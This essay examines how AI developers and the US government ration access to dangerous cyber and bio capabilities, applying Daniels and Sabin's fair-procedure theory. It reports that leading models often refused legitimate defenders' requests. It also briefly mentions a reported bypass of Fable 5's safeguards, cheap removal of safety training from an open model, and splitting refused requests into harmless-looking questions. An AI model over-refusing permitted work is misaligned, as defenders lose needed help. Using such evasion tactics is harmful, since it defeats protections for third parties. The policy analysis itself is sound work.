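# Fair and legitimate procedures for rationing access to dangerous AI capabilities

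## What it means to ration access to a dangerous AI capability

Some AI models can do things that would cause serious harm if misused, such as finding unknown flaws in power grid software or helping someone work with a dangerous virus. Because of these capabilities, developers sometimes let only approved users use such a model, or use it with fewer refusals, a practice called restricted access. The allocator is the company, agency or panel that decides who gets access, and an applicant is a person or organisation that asks for it.

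A power company and an independent security researcher may both want a model that is good at finding software flaws, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers them different access. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing and kept it from the general public. It added about 150 more organisations in June, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power among their industries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company would not name them. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers of access. Organisations with developer or enterprise accounts can apply for any of them, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* limits individuals, however experienced,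 to the Defense access tier, which does include Mythos models.

OpenAI set a similar limit on access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* reserves the preview of the model for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. A power company fits that description, but most independent researchers do not, even though one of them may well find a flaw in the company's software.

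### Dual use

The two applicants may type the same request, so the request can't be used to tell them apart. Cybersecurity capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both harmful and harmless ends. A researcher who wants to repair a known flaw may have to reproduce the attack first, and the filters that stop criminals also obstruct that work, as The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* explains.

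Biology has the same difficulty. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so does somebody who wants to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system. That person can split a request that any filter would refuse into a series of harmless-looking questions like this one. A system that uses only the text of a request will therefore refuse some honest users and help some dishonest ones. Wybitul proposes that the model refuse grey-area requests by default and answer them only for verified users. Users would have to prove their identity for moderately risky topics, at a cost of under $2 each, and hold a biosafety certificate for the riskiest.

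This mostly shifts the problem, because the allocator can also misjudge people, refusing applicants who should have access and approving others who should not. Wybitul concedes that some countries do not issue the certificates, so requiring them could shut out legitimate researchers there.

### From staged release to defenders first

Developers began to hold models back before the models could do much damage. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs of English, but published only a small version, citing fear of misuse. It released larger versions in steps and the full model that November. The delay gave outsiders time to study the program, but in the end anyone could download the full model. OpenAI could not have taken it back, because people who have a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can keep and alter them.

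In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described another arrangement, called structured access. The developer keeps the weights and offers the model through a service it controls, so it can limit use, watch for abuse and cut off abusers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) shows why that control matters by citing an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. After such a change, the developer can learn little about the altered copy from its tests of the original model.

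A developer that controls the service can use tiered release, giving different groups different levels of capability, or the same capability at different times. Anthropic took the first approach with Mythos. Its partners got the model itself, while the public got Fable 5, which runs on the same base model but passes questions to an older, weaker model when they trigger its filters for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry (Stimson Center, *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, 2026).

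Staged release and structured access aim mainly at keeping capabilities away from people who would misuse them. A proposal of 2025 for cybersecurity, differential access, added the aim of getting them to defenders sooner, or in better form, than attackers can have them. A developer chooses among three strategies, according to how dangerous the model is and how well a given defender can handle it:

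- For low-risk capabilities it promotes access. It may publish the model, or subsidise defenders who could not otherwise adopt it.
- For riskier ones it manages access, with identity checks, finer controls, and priority for defenders whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers.
- For capabilities that would give an attacker something like the reach of a state, it denies access by default and admits a select few. In one version only the operator touches the model, and it runs mock attacks on other organisations' systems so that they learn their weak points without ever holding the tool.

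On this view, refusing access also creates a security risk. A hospital that never gets the tool remains vulnerable to attackers who have found a substitute for it.

### Danger and scarcity

An allocator can turn an applicant away because of danger to third parties, meaning people who have not applied but whom misuse could harm or good use could protect. Another reason is scarcity: there may be too little computing power to serve everyone, too few reviewers to read the applications, or too few places in a programme that offers training along with the model.

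Anthropic says it limits access to Mythos because of the danger of misuse. In June 2026 it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but that it could not yet release them generally because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had robust enough safeguards. One component of OpenAI's Daybreak programme looks much more like ordinary rationing, because it distributes a limited subsidy, and whatever one utility uses is unavailable to others. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water systems, electric grid operators, community banks and others with small security budgets.

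Health care is usually rationed because resources are scarce. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on which treatments the health service in England should fund, may turn down a cancer drug because the same money would do more good for other patients, not because it suspects patients would misuse the drug. Some medical limits, such as those on antibiotics, do exist because one patient's use can endanger others.

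An allocator with scarce places has to compare applicants with one another, but one concerned only with danger can hold each applicant to a standard, which in principle everyone or nobody might pass. A patient refused scarce treatment learns that other people's needs came first, whereas a security researcher refused access to a dangerous capability learns that the allocator could not rule out a threat. The researcher's refusal is a judgement about the researcher, and evidence might overturn it.

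In practice, danger itself makes access scarce. Suppose each admitted organisation independently has a one in a thousand chance of letting a criminal use the model. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 2,000, it is about 86%. The one in a thousand is invented, but total risk does grow as more organisations are admitted, so an allocator who will accept only so much risk has a limited number of places to give, even if every applicant would pass when judged alone. Careful vetting reduces that number further because each check takes a reviewer's time. Rationing a dangerous capability is therefore more like rationing health care than their different grounds suggest, though the decision about the cancer drug doesn't involve suspicion of the applicants.

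### Whether to restrict, whom to admit, who decides

Disputes about restricted access tend to conflate whether to restrict a capability, who should get it, and who may decide. Toh and Jain separate the question of how capable a system may become from who may obtain the capability, and then ask who should assign the tiers. Developers can assign them quickly, but nobody independent checks their decisions. Regulators have authority but work slowly and use coarse thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies assignments against published criteria.

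A dispute in June 2026 shows how these questions can arise together. Amazon had told senior White House officials about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The US government responded by barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic found the order too complex to apply user by user, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised a protest letter. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by that Sunday evening, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 two days later. The signatories complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that other leading models had the same weakness.

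Their argument is mainly about whether to restrict access. A person could accept all of it and still think the government is entitled to decide. Someone else could think Anthropic was right to limit Mythos and to admit the power company, but that a private firm should not make either decision.

### The case against restricting at all

Critics of restriction hold that it concentrates power and achieves only a delay. The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, warns that access limits let a few companies and US agencies control who may use advanced AI and what answers it will give. It adds that a government can use safety rules to punish a company, and notes that the US government moved towards tighter control soon after a public clash over the military use of Claude. The R Street Institute, which argues for market-based access, expects smaller firms to lose under any tiered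 system because large firms can better afford the lawyers and lobbyists who keep them in favour. It observes that many of the defenders in OpenAI's first vetted group were also in Anthropic's.

There is little dispute about the delay. In June, Anthropic itself expected that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The Stimson Center cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 9 months.

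R Street goes further and argues that attackers already have what they need. Its main evidence comes from Aisle, a security start-up that gave eight cheap open models the code containing a FreeBSD operating system flaw made famous by Mythos. All eight detected the flaw. This is weaker evidence than R Street suggests, because Aisle supplied the relevant code, and much of the work of finding a flaw in a whole operating system is knowing where to look. R Street has stronger evidence from CyberGym, a test of reproducing real vulnerabilities, where Mythos Preview had a real but not enormous lead, scoring 83.1% against 66.6% for Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.6.

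Supporters of restriction can accept that it only delays wider access. Even a few months' lead can have lasting value, because attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders have patched it. OpenAI calls this lead a "defender's window". By the start of June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also scanned open-source software, and reviewers, nearly all from six independent firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that 90.6% of those checked were real and 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical.

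Defenders still have to repair the flaws that models find, however, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. A lead does defenders little good if they spend it listing flaws that go unrepaired. No single allocator controls how long the lead lasts, either. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly matched Mythos on cyberattack benchmarks, and OpenAI released it only about a month after Glasswing began. If OpenAI had not chosen to restrict its model too, Anthropic's restriction would have given defenders a lead of a few weeks.

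The argument from a temporary lead therefore supports a temporary restriction much more strongly than an indefinite one. Even the Stimson Center allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. But a restriction helps only the defenders who are given access. In June, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos, while Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands needed it. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, still a small fraction of those in need. R Street rightly points out that everyone else has to wait in the meantime.

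### Legitimacy and fair outcomes

If only some defenders can have access, somebody has to choose them, and the choice affects many others besides the applicants. A security vendor without access may lose customers to a rival that has it. Third parties bear most of the danger and receive most of the protection without applying. For most Glasswing partners, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Foreign states also have a stake. The organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries, whose governments learned from the US order ten days later how suddenly access could end. The Stimson Center thinks that some countries may turn to Chinese models as a result.

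People in such different positions will not agree on who should get access, and they may object in two ways. They may say the outcome is unfair because the wrong applicants got in, or that the allocator lacks legitimacy, the moral authority to decide. An allocator can have this authority even over people who disagree with its decision. For example, if a jury convicts an innocent person after a proper trial, the verdict is mistaken, but the court had the right to give it. An illegitimate decision can also produce a fair outcome. This would happen if an executive filled a programme with friends' companies and those happened to be the companies that most needed the model.

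The independent researcher could complain that the refusal was wrongful or that Anthropic lacked the authority to impose the rule. A rule that keeps all individuals out of two tiers probably refuses some people who would have used them only for good, and those refusals are wrongful whoever wrote the rule. Anthropic's authority is a separate question, on which a researcher who would have qualified and one who would not may well agree. Norman Daniels and James Sabin, who worked on the same problem in health care, argued that legitimacy depends on four procedural conditions (relevance, publicity, appeals and enforcement), because reasonable people disagree about the principles that would settle which patients should come first.

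## Accountability for reasonableness: the theory of fair procedure

Daniels, a philosopher, and Sabin, a psychiatrist, set out their theory of accountability for reasonableness in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), an article about what its subtitle calls "the legitimacy problem for insurers". *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital* notes that the theory grew out of managed care, a form of US health insurance in which the insurer holds down costs partly by deciding which treatments it will pay for. A refusal can deprive a patient of something needed to stay alive, and it often comes from an unelected private firm that saves money by refusing. In *Accountability for reasonableness* (2000), Daniels observed that clinicians, patients and the public often believed that only the "bottom line" counted in such decisions. He concluded that legitimacy depends on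 how an organisation sets its limits as well as on whether it has the authority to set them.

This origin makes the theory a natural fit for AI companies. Most theories of political legitimacy start with a state and its voters, but people who apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for access have no vote there. Insurers and AI developers have different incentives, however. An insurer keeps the money it doesn't spend, so it gains by refusing coverage. An AI developer earns money from the users it approves but also fears blame for an attack, so an outsider can't tell in advance whether self-interest will lead it to approve or refuse.

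In *Setting Limits Fairly*, Daniels and Sabin applied the theory to insurance for new technologies, drug benefits, doctors' financial incentives and public contracts for mental health care. They wrote the second edition, published in 2008, for all types of health system. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels and Sabin, 2008) reports that public systems in Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Sweden were applying the theory by then.

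### From unavoidable limits to a fair process

Daniels (2016), in *Accountability for Reasonableness and Priority Setting in Health*, argues that even a rich society cannot meet every legitimate claim to health care, because health care competes for money with schools, housing and income support. These limits exist whether or not anyone discusses them. Gray (2016), in *Hellish Decisions in Healthcare*, describes a comparison of spending across local populations in the English health service. Even after the researchers left out the top five and bottom five, the highest spending was usually at least 1.5 times the lowest, and nobody could guess where their own population ranked. Gray's likely explanation is that some services had grown faster over 40 years because their clinicians lobbied well. If so, patients of other services got less without anyone having to explain why.

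People also disagree about how to set limits. Health economists often use cost-effectiveness analysis, which ranks treatments by how much health they produce for a given sum of money. They usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. Daniels describes three conflicts between this method and what most people think is fair, which invented cases can illustrate.

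Suppose there is only one course of a drug, which would give Ann ten more years of life or Bill eight. Under cost-effectiveness analysis, Ann always gets it. Most people think Bill should get some chance at it, perhaps through a lottery weighted in Ann's favour, because he also has a great deal to gain. Now suppose both would gain the same amount but Bill is much sicker. Most people would give Bill some priority, but cost-effectiveness analysis provides no reason to favour either of them.

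The remaining conflict is over whether many small benefits can add up to outweigh a few large ones. Suppose £1 million would buy either five healthy years for each of ten dying patients or relief from a minor complaint for 1,000 people, worth 0.06 of a healthy year to each. Relieving the minor complaint would produce more quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), 60 compared with 50. Most people would let some kinds of small benefit add up like this, but not others.

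The critics of the calculation do not share an alternative principle. They want "some" priority for the sickest and "some" adding up of benefits across people, but Daniels points out that "some" does not identify a principle. When the World Health Organization discussed how to introduce HIV drugs, one side wanted to start in urban hospitals because that would reach more people. The other wanted to use clinics that would serve rural patients, even if that meant reaching fewer people. Both sides had a reasonable case, and neither could prove the other wrong.

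Several countries tried to settle such disputes by appointing national commissions to write down principles, but the principles proved too general and unclear to use. A fair procedure seemed more achievable. For example, two captains who both want to start a match can toss a coin. Both accept the toss as fair, so neither has to persuade the other. Marc Roberts, a colleague of Daniels, pointed out that this works only if people find it easier to agree on the procedure than on the question itself, which Daniels thinks is often the case.

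Daniels borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls to explain what a procedure can achieve. A criminal trial has a goal that everyone can state in advance, to convict all of the guilty and nobody else, and it can fail to meet that goal. A fair game of roulette has no such goal, so whoever wins has won fairly. Daniels places rationing nearer to roulette because people have no agreed principle for checking the result. He concludes that decisions from a fair process count as both legitimate and fair, but only "defeasibly", meaning that they are overridden if somebody later finds an argument against them that persuades everyone.

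### The four conditions and a proposed fifth

Daniels and Sabin worded their conditions for organisations that limit health care. *Rationing for medicines by health care providers in Indonesia* gives a version that amounts to this:

- Relevance: the organisation must base its limits on information and values that fair-minded people can agree are relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
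- Publicity: the public must have access to the decisions and to the reasons for them.
- Appeals: people must have a way to challenge decisions and resolve disputes, including a chance to get a decision revised when further evidence or arguments appear.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

The relevance condition requires people to agree that a consideration bears on the decision, but not on how much weight it should have. For example, the members of a hospital board might all accept that the severity of an illness and the cost of a drug matter, but disagree about which matters more, and so take a vote. Daniels leaves open whether a simple majority should be enough.

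The publicity condition requires an insurer to disclose more than the market does. Customers can already read which treatments a policy covers, and Daniels wants the insurer to publish its reasons for excluding others. Daniels wrote in 2000 that "there must be no secrets where justice is involved," because people should not have to accept a decision that affects their well-being without knowing its grounds. An organisation can develop its reasons as cases arise, rather than write all its principles in advance, provided that it discloses them. Daniels expects the public to learn from those cases why limits are necessary and how to set them.

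Appeals can improve the rules as well as correct mistakes. Daniels cites committees on new medical technologies whose revised decisions were more sensitive to differences between patients. He still wanted a separate way for the people affected to appeal, since a committee that revises its own work may never hear from them.

Daniels and Sabin were open to adding conditions. In *Priority setting in hospitals*, Gibson, Martin and Singer (2005) studied hospital planning in Toronto, where executives had designed the process to include senior and middle-level managers and clinicians. Three differences in power limited how inclusive it was, so they proposed an "empowerment condition" that calls for efforts to "minimise power differences in the decision-making context" and to give people effective opportunities to take part.

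Daniels noticed something similar in 2000, when he compared two of the technology committees. The single lay member of the cardiac committee was less effective than the three lay members of the cancer committee. A lone lay member may therefore have little influence. A researcher who fills in an AI company's access form is not on a committee at all, and takes no part in writing the rule that keeps individuals out of the higher tiers.

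### Objections and replies

Much of the theory depends on the meaning of "fair-minded". Daniels and Sabin use the word for people who "seek to cooperate with others on terms they can justify to each other" (quoted in Gray). They compare such people to players who accept the rules that bring out a game's skills, or who sometimes ask for better rules. This definition requires moral judgements before any procedure begins. Suppose some members of an insurance plan think that whoever pays the most should get treatment first. The insurer can set their view aside only by making the moral judgement that other members should not have to accept it. *Integrating health technology assessment and the right to health* accordingly counts only three of the four conditions as procedural, because the relevance condition restricts the content of a decision.

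Daniels does not claim that his conditions are morally neutral. In 2016 he called relevance, publicity and revisability "substantive" and only enforcement "formal". In *Just health*, he answered the bioethicist Annette Rid, who had found the relevance condition unclear and thought it contributed little. He wrote that he did not expect consensus and that a vote might be necessary, but that deliberation should be based on reasons that even the losers would agree are relevant. This is a good answer when people dispute the weight of a reason, but it is less helpful when they dispute whether something is a reason at all, as they might over the nationality of somebody who wants to use an AI model.

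A well-run procedure might also produce an unjust result. An insurer could publish its reasons and hear every appeal, and still refuse to cover an illness that mostly affects an unpopular minority. Daniels and Sabin reply that justice limits what any procedure may decide and rules out discrimination. Daniels sees two differences between rationing and gambling. Roulette has no such limit on its outcomes, and someone may yet find a principle that settles a rationing problem.

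The reply deals with gross injustice, but the theory would still permit a wide range of decisions. Charlton and DiStefano object that procedural approaches may be indeterminate and may not be enough to ensure a just distribution. They propose adding a test of coherence. Some such test is needed because an allocator could put speed first for one water company and caution first for another just like it. Even if it gave a relevant reason each time, the second company would have a fair complaint.

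In *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, Badano (2017) argues that the relevance condition admits too many considerations. Almost anything can affect value for money in health care, so decision-makers end up with long lists of criteria and no rule for weighing them. The condition also permits heavy use of cost-effectiveness analysis, under which small gains for many people can outweigh large losses for a few. In the invented case above, it would let ten people die five years early to relieve a minor complaint in 1,000. Badano, following Rawls, objects that this treats society like a single person, who may reasonably accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow.

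Badano also objects that people who weigh criteria by intuition cannot fully explain the result, which lets powerful interests hide their influence. The example is Herceptin, a breast cancer drug. In 2005 early trials suggested that it could help women with early-stage disease. Newspapers attacked the "red tape" that kept it from patients, and a patient group marched on Downing Street. The European regulator still lacked the information it needed to assess the drug's safety for that use. Patricia Hewitt, the health secretary, nevertheless said she wanted it widely used, and met the staff of a local health authority that had insisted on waiting for a licence. The authority reversed its decision after the meeting.

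Badano suggests replacing relevance with "full acceptability", under which decision-makers look for reasons that every reasonable person can accept. Since every allocation has losers, they would compare people's claims in pairs and choose the arrangement that is most acceptable to the person who likes it least. A dying patient's claim to five years is much stronger than anyone's claim to 0.06 years, so the ten patients would come first.

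Daniels had already answered part of this objection. He treats cost-effectiveness analysis as an input to deliberation, never as the decision itself, and he wants decision-makers to give reasons for the weights they choose. Badano grants that publicity helps, since no health authority would openly say that it had funded Herceptin to please the manufacturer. He also accepts that no theory can do without intuition altogether. The rest of the objection is still serious, because Daniels's theory applies where people run out of agreed reasons, and a decision-maker under pressure can then present the convenient weighting as the one that seemed right.

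Others may find the theory undemocratic, since the organisation makes the decision and the people affected can only challenge it afterwards. Daniels replies that published reasons educate everyone with a stake in the decision and connect the work of health institutions to wider democratic debate. That defence is easier to make for a public health service than for a private company. Voters who learn why their health service refuses a drug can elect a government that will fund it, but an insurer's customers can only complain or leave.

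Another worry is that if the right process is enough to make a decision legitimate, there may seem to be little need for moral argument. Badano's references include a 2008 polemic by Richard Ashcroft titled *Fair process and the redundancy of bioethics*. Daniels's writings suggest, on the contrary, that moral argument is most of what participants in the process do. He rejects methods that rank options by adding up people's preferences, because they reveal what a group likes without showing what it ought to do. He also wants the official assessment of new treatments to cover fairness as well as safety and cost. Still, his theory does not rely on philosophers settling these questions before a decision is due.

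Daniels himself acknowledges that vested interests can capture a deliberation and that a charismatic member can sway it, as happens on juries. He admits that nobody knows how to write rules that reliably prevent this, and that such processes can be "fig leaves" for the people who really hold power. A group of Chinese health ministers once asked him whether the process "worked", and in 2016 he still thought it too soon to tell. Researchers had checked whether organisations met the four conditions, but had not measured how meeting them affected the decisions. Effects on fairness are harder to measure than effects on legitimacy, because the argument for the procedure begins with the lack of an agreed standard of fairness.

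### Where dangerous AI differs from health care

Some applicants for restricted access lie about who they are or what they intend. Patients may exaggerate too, but a scan or biopsy can often show whether they have the disease, while no test can show what a person will do with a model. The theory bases legitimacy on what fair-minded people can accept. Someone who plans to attack a hospital is not seeking terms the hospital could accept, so in principle their objection to a refusal has no weight. But the allocator cannot tell which objections to ignore, so it has to offer everybody the same procedure to treat honest applicants fairly.

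Deception also makes the decision less like roulette and more like a criminal trial. Everyone can say in advance that the allocator should admit the applicants who will not misuse the model and refuse the rest. A fair hearing does not make a wrongful refusal correct, so the allocator has to show not only that its reasons are relevant but also that its checks are reasonably accurate.

Reasonable disagreement returns when the evidence is uncertain, as it nearly always is. Suppose an allocator considers approving someone it should have refused to be *k* times as bad as refusing someone it should have approved. If the probability that an applicant will misuse the model is *p*, approval has the greater expected harm when *pk* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(*k* + 1). An allocator that sets *k* at 999 should therefore refuse anyone whose probability of misuse is above 1 in 1,000, while one that sets it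 at 99 should refuse only those above 1 in 100. On the same evidence, the first would refuse an applicant with a probability of 1 in 200 and the second would approve them. No fact about the applicant can settle which value of *k* is right, so Daniels's case for a fair process applies to that choice.

Published rules can help people evade them. A fraudster who reads that an allocator trusts a certain kind of company registration may well be able to acquire one, whereas a patient who reads that an insurer covers a drug only for a certain tumour cannot acquire the tumour. Daniels's ban on secrets therefore needs exceptions here. An allocator can still meet much of the publicity condition, because it can disclose whom it excludes and why without disclosing how it detects forged documents. Explaining a refusal to an individual applicant is harder, because a more specific explanation helps an honest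 applicant to appeal but also helps a dishonest one to try again.

When an AI company mistakenly approves a criminal, the harm falls largely on outsiders, who may never have heard of the company. The people who lose when an insurer pays for one patient's expensive drug are mainly other members of the same plan. Some medical decisions do put outsiders at risk. Academic Influence's *Norman Daniels* lists a 1998 paper of his on transplanting animal organs into people, subtitled "Individual benefit versus collective risk". Such a transplant might save the patient but also spread a new infection to others. With dangerous AI, though, protecting outsiders is the main reason to restrict access at all.

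Versions of the relevance condition differ on whose agreement counts. *Health care priority setting* lists managers, clinicians, patients and consumers, while the Indonesian study's version includes "affected others". An AI allocator needs the wider wording because third parties have the most at stake, both when it approves an attacker and when it refuses a defender.

The appeals condition needs a larger change. A refused researcher knows about the refusal and can contest it, but the people endangered by a careless approval will probably learn of it only after an attack. If only refused applicants appeal, appeals can only enlarge the group with access. The dispute over Herceptin involved a milder form of this imbalance. Women who wanted the drug could march for it, but the patients who stood to lose other treatment to pay for it couldn't know that they were the ones affected.

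Full acceptability does not solve the problem of outsiders. If decision-makers compare only what each person stands to lose, someone who might die in an engineered epidemic always has a stronger claim than a researcher who wants a tool, so nobody would ever get access. If they discount each loss by its probability, the answer depends on a probability nobody knows.

Applicants and allocators also have no common budget or membership. Members of an insurance plan pay into one pool, so money not spent on one patient can treat another, and could treat the same patient next year. A patient who is refused treatment therefore has a reason to accept the decision even without trusting the insurer. *Health care priority setting* reflects this arrangement when it ties relevance to the needs of a "covered population". A security researcher in Nigeria who is refused access by an American company belongs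 to no such population. The refusal frees no money for the researcher's later needs, and at most it reduces a risk the researcher shares with everyone else.

That shared risk is the closest equivalent to a common pool. Protection from attack could replace health as the shared goal of deliberation, and it would exclude some bad reasons, such as a security vendor's wish to keep a rival out. But the researcher's claim is weaker than the patient's. Daniels holds that societies owe people health care because health protects the range of lives open to them, and nobody has a comparable claim to a software tool. The people the researcher would have protected, such as the patients of a hospital with a flaw in its systems, have a stronger claim than the researcher does.

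These differences affect some steps of Daniels's argument more than others. His first premise, that limits are unavoidable, has to be replaced. A health service faces scarcity whatever it decides, while a developer chooses to restrict a model and must justify that choice, then justify it again once similar models are freely available. His claim that people disagree about principles applies almost unchanged. Some people would admit the organisations that protect the most people, some would put the worst-defended first, and others would give every qualified applicant a chance. His point that there is no agreed principle also applies to those choices and to the value of *k*, but not to whether a particular applicant is lying.

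The final step, from an acceptable process to the authority to decide, needs the most support. Daniels separates the question of who has authority from how they use it, and his four conditions mainly address the second. An insurer can cite a contract with its members, and a public health service can cite the law. A developer can cite its ownership of the model, which may explain why it is free to refuse a customer, but not why people who never dealt with the company should accept the risks it takes when it grants access.

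## How companies and the US government decide who gets restricted models

Anthropic itself chose the first partners for Claude Mythos in April 2026. By October it was running an application system with identity checks, three tiers and caps on the number of users, and OpenAI had built a similar system with two tiers. The US government got involved in June and now helps Anthropic review applicants for the highest tier.

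### From chosen partners to open applications

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, it named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits. After the preview period, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

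For the June expansion, Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It chose them after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

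OpenAI based access on users' identity. A week after the Glasswing launch, it added tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security professionals. Users who passed stricter verification got more powerful capabilities, and those in the top tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive rollout.

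A company that picks its partners can get to know each of them, but an organisation it has never heard of has little chance of getting access. If it takes applications instead, some applicants will be dishonest, so it has to check what every applicant claims.

In August, Anthropic began giving more defenders indirect access to Mythos 5. Customers on its Enterprise plan can have the model scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs, but they cannot type requests to it. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly, and that somebody who receives only a patch or a security alert can do much less harm. This reasoning holds better for patches than for lists of flaws, which an attacker could also use, so the safety of the arrangement depends heavily on customers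 scanning only code they own.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program, which offered a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October it divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these terms:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
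|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

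An applicant signs in to an online portal and applies as a business or an individual. Individuals need a passport, driving licence or similar photo document, and may have to take a live selfie. A business also supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and only someone with administrative control of its account can apply. Both describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. An approval covers one account, so a company with two accounts has to apply for each.

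Organisations that want Defense Access must also declare that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. They have to replace their API keys, the codes that let software call the model, at least once a week. For Red Team Access, Anthropic adds requirements such as background checks and company-controlled devices, and asks for evidence that depends on the kind of applicant:

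- An in-house team, whose members attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses, needs proof that the employer takes security seriously. A current security certificate will do, or a programme that has paid outsiders to report flaws for at least 12 months. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its skill through certifications, published work or a redacted report.
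- A security testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, or recent credit for a publicly catalogued flaw.
- A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and two certified testers. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
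- A government team provides much the same evidence as an in-house team, but does not have to document a wider security programme.

Anthropic asks for links to registries and certification directories that its reviewers can check for themselves. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have permission to test critical systems and must describe work they could not do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each of these applications "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Its rules leave open whether officials can veto an applicant.

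Under these rules, a power company and an independent researcher would normally both get Defense Access. Anthropic recommends that tier for most operators of critical infrastructure and warns that running such infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access. But it is also moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, so a utility that joined Glasswing in June will be in the highest tier, while a similar utility that applies now will probably get the lowest. Anthropic vetted the first utility earlier, using different criteria, but has not explained why the difference in access should last.

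An organisation that applies for an upper tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. Rejected applicants can keep using Anthropic's public models and can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but the rules don't describe a way to appeal.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI adopted its current system on 10 August, dividing its Daybreak cybersecurity programme into two tiers, Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the change came days after OpenAI delayed another model, Astra, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Meanwhile, leading models had frequently been refusing requests from many defenders.

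Blue access removes an outer layer of filters from some of OpenAI's general models. Red access adds models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models comply with advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Blue access therefore does very little for professional exploit developers, but it is more useful to teams that investigate attacks or check patches.

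OpenAI takes applications from enterprises, governments and individuals aged 18 or over. Any employee can start an enterprise's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security skills and the defensive work it plans to do. It considers the results of identity and trust checks, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion lets OpenAI choose between harmless applicants by how much they could help others. A contract or purchase does not guarantee access.

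The current tiers give access to these models:

| Models | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
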